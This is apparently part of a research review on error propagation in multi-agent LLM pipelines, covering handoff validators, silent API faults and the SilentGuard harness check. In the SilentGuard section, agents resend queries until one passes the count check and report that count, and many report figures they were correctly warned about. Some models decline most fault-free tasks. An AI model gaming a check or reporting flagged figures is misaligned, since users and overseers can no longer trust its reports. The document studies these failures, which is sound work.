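Whether later steps correct an error probably depends on what information the model has. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), models passed written answers along 500 chains covering ten fields. In chains of three agents, the average score for factual errors fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. A model can often correct an error about a well-known fact from memory, but it is less likely to have memorized a company's costs in a particular year.

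*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tracked results that were more than 5% off because of accumulated rounding or unit-conversion mistakes. The rate of these errors was between 20.9% and 24.1% at baseline. It fell to 18.3% in teams where a coordinating agent or the other agents reviewed the work, but rose to 26.4% in teams that combined both. Adding reviewers also adds handoffs, which may explain the increase. The study doesn't separate unit mistakes from rounding, so the benefit of review for unit mistakes alone is unknown.

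Looking a value up once and reusing it keeps a pipeline consistent, but it preserves any mistake in the first lookup. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested this with planted errors about which entity a name referred to. Reusing the first answer for the rest of the run made errors spread three times as much on average across eight models, and 8.5 times as much in the worst-affected model. A second, independent check by a small model reduced the spread by 79%, and the study recommends such a check just before any risky action. An error in a stored exchange rate or converted total could spread the same way, so a payment agent has reason to check the amount again before sending it.

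### False alarms at handoffs

Only one of the 266 flags in the financial pipeline was wrong, but that checker had access to the correct answers. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) reports a much higher rate of wrong flags for a company's rule-based validator, which compared each handoff with limits and expected values that its developers had set. The tests used six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage, with 6 to 15 agents each.

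The validator stopped 94 runs. In 45 of them it caught the planted error, and in 13 it caught a real, unplanted error, such as a deal total that didn't match its line items. One halt was a justified request for help, and the other 35 (37%) were false alarms. In one successful catch, the validator stopped an insurance payout of €1,310 that should have been €810. But it also stopped four correct refusals to pay because it compared €0 with the payout expected for a valid claim, and in another case it mistook transaction counts for tax rates. Most of the false alarms came from faults in the validator's software and had nothing to do with the size of a number.

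Stopping a run at an early handoff also prevents all later work. When Elina counted false alarms as failures, the checked pipelines did worse than the unchecked ones in four of the six workflows. An earlier version of the paper reported gains in all six because some of its scoring programs treated any early halt as a success. A developer can avoid much of this loss by setting the validator to only issue warnings at first and reviewing what it would have blocked.

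### How far errors travel in long runs

Unlike experiments with planted errors, records of failed runs show how far an agent's own errors travel. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run. Agents then reused the wrong information at a median of five recorded points before the failure became visible.

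Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to cause a visible failure, compared with 5 for facts the agent had made up. A unit slip is usually a misread observation, because the agent misinterprets a correct source. The comparison includes only 10 misread observations and 25 made-up facts, so the true difference could be small. The study also did not have humans check Claude's records, although in 59% of the runs where earlier human reviewers had marked a mistake, the origin Claude chose was within one step of it.

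In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the information that had caused the problem. The sample leaves out runs in which an agent corrected itself, so these percentages describe only failures.

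When a check flags a wrong figure, the pipeline has to recalculate everything derived from it, which it can do only if it has recorded where each result came from. Wang and colleagues judged that recording the source of stored facts would have been the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control.

### Changed units in the input

*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) comes closer to testing unit errors. The study ran 32 tasks with attached files, first with clean data and then with damaged data, for 614 pairs of runs. One kind of damage converted the values in a table to another unit without changing the label. Another altered numbers in documents, and others affected images, audio or the layout of a table.

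| Effect of the damaged data | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Different steps, same answer | 40.3% |
| Different steps, different answer | 39.9% |
| Nearly the same steps, different answer | 15.3% |
| No effect | 4.5% |

In the silent faults, which make up the 15.3%, the agents called the same tools in the same order at about the normal cost, so a monitor that checks for errors, retries or high spending would have missed them. Mazhar and colleagues name unit mismatches and altered numbers among the causes but do not give a separate rate for either.

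A badly misaligned table tended to disrupt a run at once, while a slightly wrong number could pass through extraction and validation and change the agents' behaviour only when one of them used it in a comparison. Mazhar and colleagues suggest checking for parsing faults early and calculation faults late. A check at the calculation stage would catch a unit slip only if the result looked odd, whereas comparing the unit label with the values may catch it at the start.

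### An agent that does astrophysics

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested an agent system for cosmology on 14 calculations, running each ten times. With the software's documentation available, the system scored 0.85 out of 1 on average, but only 0.09 on one calculation. In most runs of that calculation, the agent left out a single setting, which made the curve wrong by a factor of about 100,000 without triggering an error message. In all of the runs, it also omitted one part of the signal. The agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, so current models probably make such mistakes less often.

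Repeating that calculation would have been a weak check, because most runs made the same mistake. Repetition would have worked much better in a second set of tests, where the system had to work through several stages of analysis. In five runs, its estimates of the mass of the dark matter around one galaxy differed by a factor of almost 800. None came with a warning that it was unreliable, but anyone who compared two of them could have seen that something was wrong.

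Another task asked for the mass at which the relationship between a planet's mass and its radius changes. One run gave the logarithm of this mass as 4.94, on a scale that did not match the other runs. If the unit is Earth masses, this means about 140 for a natural logarithm, close to the published value of 127, or about 87,000 for a base-10 logarithm. The result may well have been right, but Rawat and Flek could not compare it with the others because its unit was unclear.

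## Trials that compare self-checks with external validators

When a check flags a value, either the agent or the code around it decides what happens next. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compared the two arrangements on the same tasks, faults and models. Its validator, SilentGuard, runs in the harness, the program that carries out an agent's tool calls.

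### A count with a missing filter

Many databases have an API that counts the records meeting a list of conditions. If a request gets the name of one condition slightly wrong, some APIs ignore that condition and count the records that meet the others. They return a plausible number with no error message, and its magnitude is wrong for reasons unrelated to units. Dip and colleagues sent such requests to 15 public research APIs, and 10 returned the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, which is 691 times too large.

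SilentGuard tests each count against a rule that any correct API obeys:

records that meet a condition + records that do not = records counted without that condition

Suppose 90 of the 120 tumour samples in a catalogue passed quality control. When an agent asks how many passed, SilentGuard also queries how many did not pass and how many tumour samples there are in total. A working API returns 90, 30 and 120, and the first two add up to the third. An API that ignores the quality condition returns 120 each time, which fails the check because 120 + 120 is not 120. The check also catches an API that adds one to every count, an error too small for any range check to find, because 91 + 31 is 122 and the API returns a total of 121.

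But an API that multiplied every count by 1,000 would pass, since 90,000 + 30,000 = 120,000.

SilentGuard applies the rule to each condition in turn. If a count fails, the harness repeats the request. If the count fails again, the harness removes the number from the reply and tells the agent to query another way or answer that the count cannot be determined. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two other answers, it enters "cannot be determined" itself.

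### Warning and withholding with the same check

In each of the main test's 36 tasks, agents had to count how many of a catalogue's 400 records met two or three conditions. Each of seven open models attempted every task twice without a fault and twice with each of six kinds of fault. The faults repeated on every call. The catalogue returned only counts, so agents could not inspect the records. The table gives averages over the seven models, with results for tasks without a fault in the last column.

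| Safeguard | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Checklist for tool results | 72.3% | 16.2% | 11.5% | 84.1% |
| Reviewing model | 73.8% | 15.8% | 10.4% | 80.4% |
| Warning from the count check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
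| Withholding (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The reviewing model had little chance of helping because it examined each call before execution, and the fault was in the server.

In a second comparison, a judge model examined each count with or without the results of SilentGuard's extra queries. Its verdict either went to the agent as advice or could make the harness block the count. The share of wrong answers fell only when the judge had the query results and could block the count.

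| | Judge advises | Judge blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra queries | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| With the extra queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

Dip and colleagues conclude that a reliable check needs evidence, but that evidence alone is not enough. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. When it could only advise, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. The agents had noticed the warnings. In a trial of an earlier version, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Hospital staff also override most drug alerts, but many of those alerts are unnecessary, whereas most of the warnings given to the agents were correct.

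Allowing the agent to answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers only when the agent also received a warning. With the prompt alone, 73.3% of answers were wrong, compared with 18.2% when the warning was added. The 18.2% is an average across models whose rates ranged from 0% to 59%. Enforcement by the harness removed most of this variation, and no model gave more than 4% wrong answers under SilentGuard.

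The drop from 70.1% to 1.7% overstates what enforcement adds, because SilentGuard's messages also permit the agent to abstain. The fairer comparison is between 18.2% and 1.7%. Part of that gap is built in, because the harness writes the final answer if the agent keeps offering unchecked counts.

Hiding the failed count also mattered. In a variant where the harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had sent different queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

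### Stronger models

Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took the same test. Without a safeguard, they were wrong about as often as the open models.

| Model | No safeguard | Warning | Warning and permission | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol gave the most wrong answers without a safeguard but responded best to a warning, so a model's score without a safeguard is a poor guide to how it will respond to a warning. Warnings also appeared to reduce accuracy on fault-free tasks, where the three models averaged 92.1% correct with no safeguard, 71.8% in the warning condition and 98.1% with withholding. The drop is hard to explain, because the check raised no false alarms on correct counts when the researchers ran it without a model. These runs took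 place on a company's internal platform, and the company does not release the logs.

In the closest comparison of a self-check with an external validator, both used the same rule. Dip and colleagues explained the counting rule to the models and told them to apply it themselves before answering. The GPT-5.6 models gave 4.5% wrong answers but got only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks right, apparently because they mostly declined to answer. The open models still gave 56.2% wrong answers. Explaining the rule was evidently not enough for either group to apply it well.

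### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding the answer, and it also withheld some correct counts. One of the six faults broke only queries containing "not", so SilentGuard's extra query failed even though the agent's own count was right. This fault probably accounts for most of the 16.4% of answers that were correct without a safeguard.

The same thing happened with six new kinds of fault, which the researchers wrote after finishing the method. They ran 216 counts through the harness without a model. With no check, 61.1% were wrong. SilentGuard cut this to 24.5%, and the remaining errors all came from faults that did not break its rule. It withheld 122 counts, of which 79 were wrong and 43 were right. When a sum fails, at least one of its three counts must be wrong, but it may not be the agent's.

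Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and "cannot be determined" scores zero. On the original faults, withholding loses 14.0 correct answers per 100 and avoids 72.3 wrong ones, so it scores better if λ is above 14.0/72.3, or about 0.2. On the new faults, the threshold is about 0.5. In a further test that required agents to list the matching records, the threshold on new faults was 1.9, because withholding cut correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%.

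Automatic repair was less safe. When a count failed its check, one version recalculated it by a different method. On the faults it was built for, this version got 57.3% of answers right and 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts out of 216 and marked 49 of those wrong counts as verified.

SilentGuard's overhead is moderate. A faulty run took 9.2 seconds without a safeguard, 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 47.2 seconds with the advising judge. SilentGuard itself makes no extra model calls, but its agents took more turns than unguarded agents and used nearly three times as many tokens.

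Agents recovered much more often when the check gave them a way to correct the request. On nine of the real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, and 89.8% of the answers were wrong. When a simple validator compared the names in each request with the API's published list and rejected unknown ones, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The validator produced an error where the fault had previously gone unreported, and for some of the APIs the error message listed the correct name.

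That validator had no effect when the field name was right but the value was in the wrong format. In one test, the documentation gave dates as day/month/year, the API silently ignored dates in that format, and every answer was wrong. This error is closer to a unit slip, where the field is correct but its number follows another convention. A different check, which changed the date and looked for a change in the count, reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but 77.1% of answers became "cannot be determined".

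### Exact and probable checks on quantities

SilentGuard withholds a value only when it breaks an exact rule, one that every correct result satisfies. It also has rules learned from fault-free examples, such as "this field is always positive". A learned rule may only reflect a small sample, so it can flag a correct value. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the same correct value fails again.

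Dip and colleagues estimate the false alarm rate of a learned rule as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of fault-free examples that obeyed it. The harness withholds a value if the estimate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 examples. No learned rule in their tests had more than 52, which gives 1.85%, so the harness gave warnings for learned rules but never withheld values because of them. When they made it withhold values anyway, agents completed slightly fewer tasks (32.1% instead of 33.5%).

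The trial covered no units, but the same distinction applies to checks on quantities.

| Check on a quantity | What a failure shows | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The unit label differs from the unit the field requires | The number needs converting | Exact |
| The unit label is missing | Nobody can convert the number safely | Exact |
| A sum mixes dimensions | The formula or a label is wrong | Exact |
| The parts do not add up to the total | At least one figure is wrong | Exact, if the parts are complete and rounding is allowed for |
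| The value is outside its usual range | The value is unusual | Probable |
| The value is far from last year's | Something changed, perhaps the unit | Probable |

A check is called exact here if failing it proves there is an error, even though a wrong figure can still pass. In the invented annual report, a check for a missing label would have stopped the revenue figure at the first handoff, but a check against the sum of the company's divisions would have let it through.

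The 1% cutoff is also too simple for range checks. Limits at three standard deviations would meet the cutoff and so qualify for withholding values, but when errors are rare, most of the values they flag can be correct, as calculated earlier.

### Warnings that helped

Warnings did much better in another trial. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that checks results against rules learned from fault-free runs and never blocks anything. When a result breaks a rule, the agent receives it with a notice that names the problem and lists other tools that could do the same step. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, these notices raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%.

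When Dip and colleagues used the same kind of notice in their counting test, 72.2% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% without it. The effect was small mainly because the learned rules fired on only 3.5% of faulty runs, since a wrong count is still a positive whole number in the right field. They also fired on 6.2% of fault-free runs. ToolMaze's faults, such as negative prices, are much easier to detect with rules of this kind.

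The agents in ToolMaze also had alternative tools, and after a notice they switched to one of the listed tools 48.6% of the time. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that the measurable benefit came from this list. A notice without the list was no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. In the counting test, by contrast, querying the catalogue again ran into the same fault. When Dip's team added the names of recovery tools to their own warning, the agents mostly responded by stopping. Wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 9.8%.

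So the two results are compatible. Dip and colleagues also found that notices helped on ToolMaze itself, where SilentGuard has only learned rules and can only warn. Agents with notices completed 30.5% of the tasks with silent faults, compared with 23.2% for agents with a checklist. Sending every call twice did better than SilentGuard or the notices on faults that cleared by themselves, but it also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run.

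A run can count as completed even when it contains wrong numbers. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran a further test with faults modelled on real incidents. Corrupted values spread in about a fifth of the runs where they could be traced, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as completed. In their retail test, one rule required an order's net payment to equal the total of its items. Notices that this rule had been broken made no difference for one model, which completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without them, and the other model's gain of 6 points could be chance. Most of the tasks did not depend on the altered amount, so completion is weak evidence that the agent noticed it.

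Notices also have a small downside when nothing is wrong. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, false alarms accompanied five failures where the matching run without notices succeeded, and five successes where it failed.

### Checks on dimensions and simulation inputs

The dimension test in *AI Buckingham*, described earlier, combines a model's judgement with an outside source. A program retrieves matching entries from 247 reference records, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, compares them with the dimensions the first model assigned. If they conflict, the first model can revise its answer once. The table gives the success rates before and after that revision.

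| Model assigning dimensions | Success before revision | Success after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

In one case that was corrected, GPT-5 mini had read the symbol η as magnetic diffusivity instead of electrical resistivity. Both are real quantities, so the mistake could be found only by comparing the symbol's meaning in this problem with a definition. Advice was enough here because the model could work out the right answer once it knew where the conflict was. The trial didn't test a reviewer without the records, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the records and how much from a second attempt. The test also checks dimensions but not unit slips.

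*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written request into a simulation of carbon dioxide stored underground. The model interprets the request and drafts the input file, while ordinary code converts units, calculates pressures and checks the result. Giving the model documentation and examples raised the number of correctly structured files from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20, but none of the simulations passed all the checks. All 20 passed once code calculated the starting conditions and well settings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit conversion, and the researchers had developed the code using the same two problems they tested it on.

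One failure during development shows why the choice of exact rule matters. A request specified injecting 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitoring until day 3,650. The model wrote files with a rate of 5 or 10 kg per second and no stop time. At 10 kg per second for the full 3,650 days, the simulation would inject 12.5 times the requested amount. The mass-conservation check still passed, because the stored gas matched the gas the simulation had injected. Taverniers and colleagues fixed this by comparing the rate and duration in the file with those in the request.

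A range check would not replace that comparison. In another test, the researchers gave the sealing rock above the reservoir the permeability of the storage rock, a normal value for rock but wrong for that layer. The simulation ran and passed its physics checks. When a check of this kind finds a mismatch and no fixed correction applies, the system keeps the file for a person to review rather than substituting a more plausible value.

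### The case for self-checks

The best argument for a self-check is that nobody has to write a rule in advance. A model that has read an annual report can flag $201 of revenue per employee as absurd, even if no developer thought to test that ratio. It can also use context that a validator ignores, such as the year beside an old population figure.

The counting test barely tested this ability, because the records were synthetic, the agent saw only a count, and a wrong count looked like a right one. The failure of the judge without extra queries is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would notice the $201. Earlier tests are better evidence, and the strongest current models found nearly all the large planted errors in medical physics calculations when asked to look for them.

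The counting test gives stronger evidence of failure at the next step of a self-check, in which the agent acts on its doubt. Most of the agents received a correct warning, lowered their stated confidence and still reported the number. An agent's own doubt is no more likely to stop it than an outside warning. Permission to abstain helps, but how much depends on the model.

Writing rules in advance also takes less work than is assumed in the argument. Dip and colleagues examined 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs and found that 61 allowed some exact check of the result. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program derived 15,041 rules from 400 fault-free tasks, and building the rule sets took seconds with no model calls. However, on the faults modelled on real incidents, these rules caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 errors hidden in plausible text.

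A reading model is most useful for checking text, where it can notice, for example, "in thousands" in a footnote that no parser was written to handle. Neither trial tested a reviewing model on those text errors. Such a model would not need to make the final decision, because the harness can act on its verdict, as it did with the blocking judge. But even when shown the extra queries, that judge flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs, while the sum it was judging raised no false alarms on correct counts.
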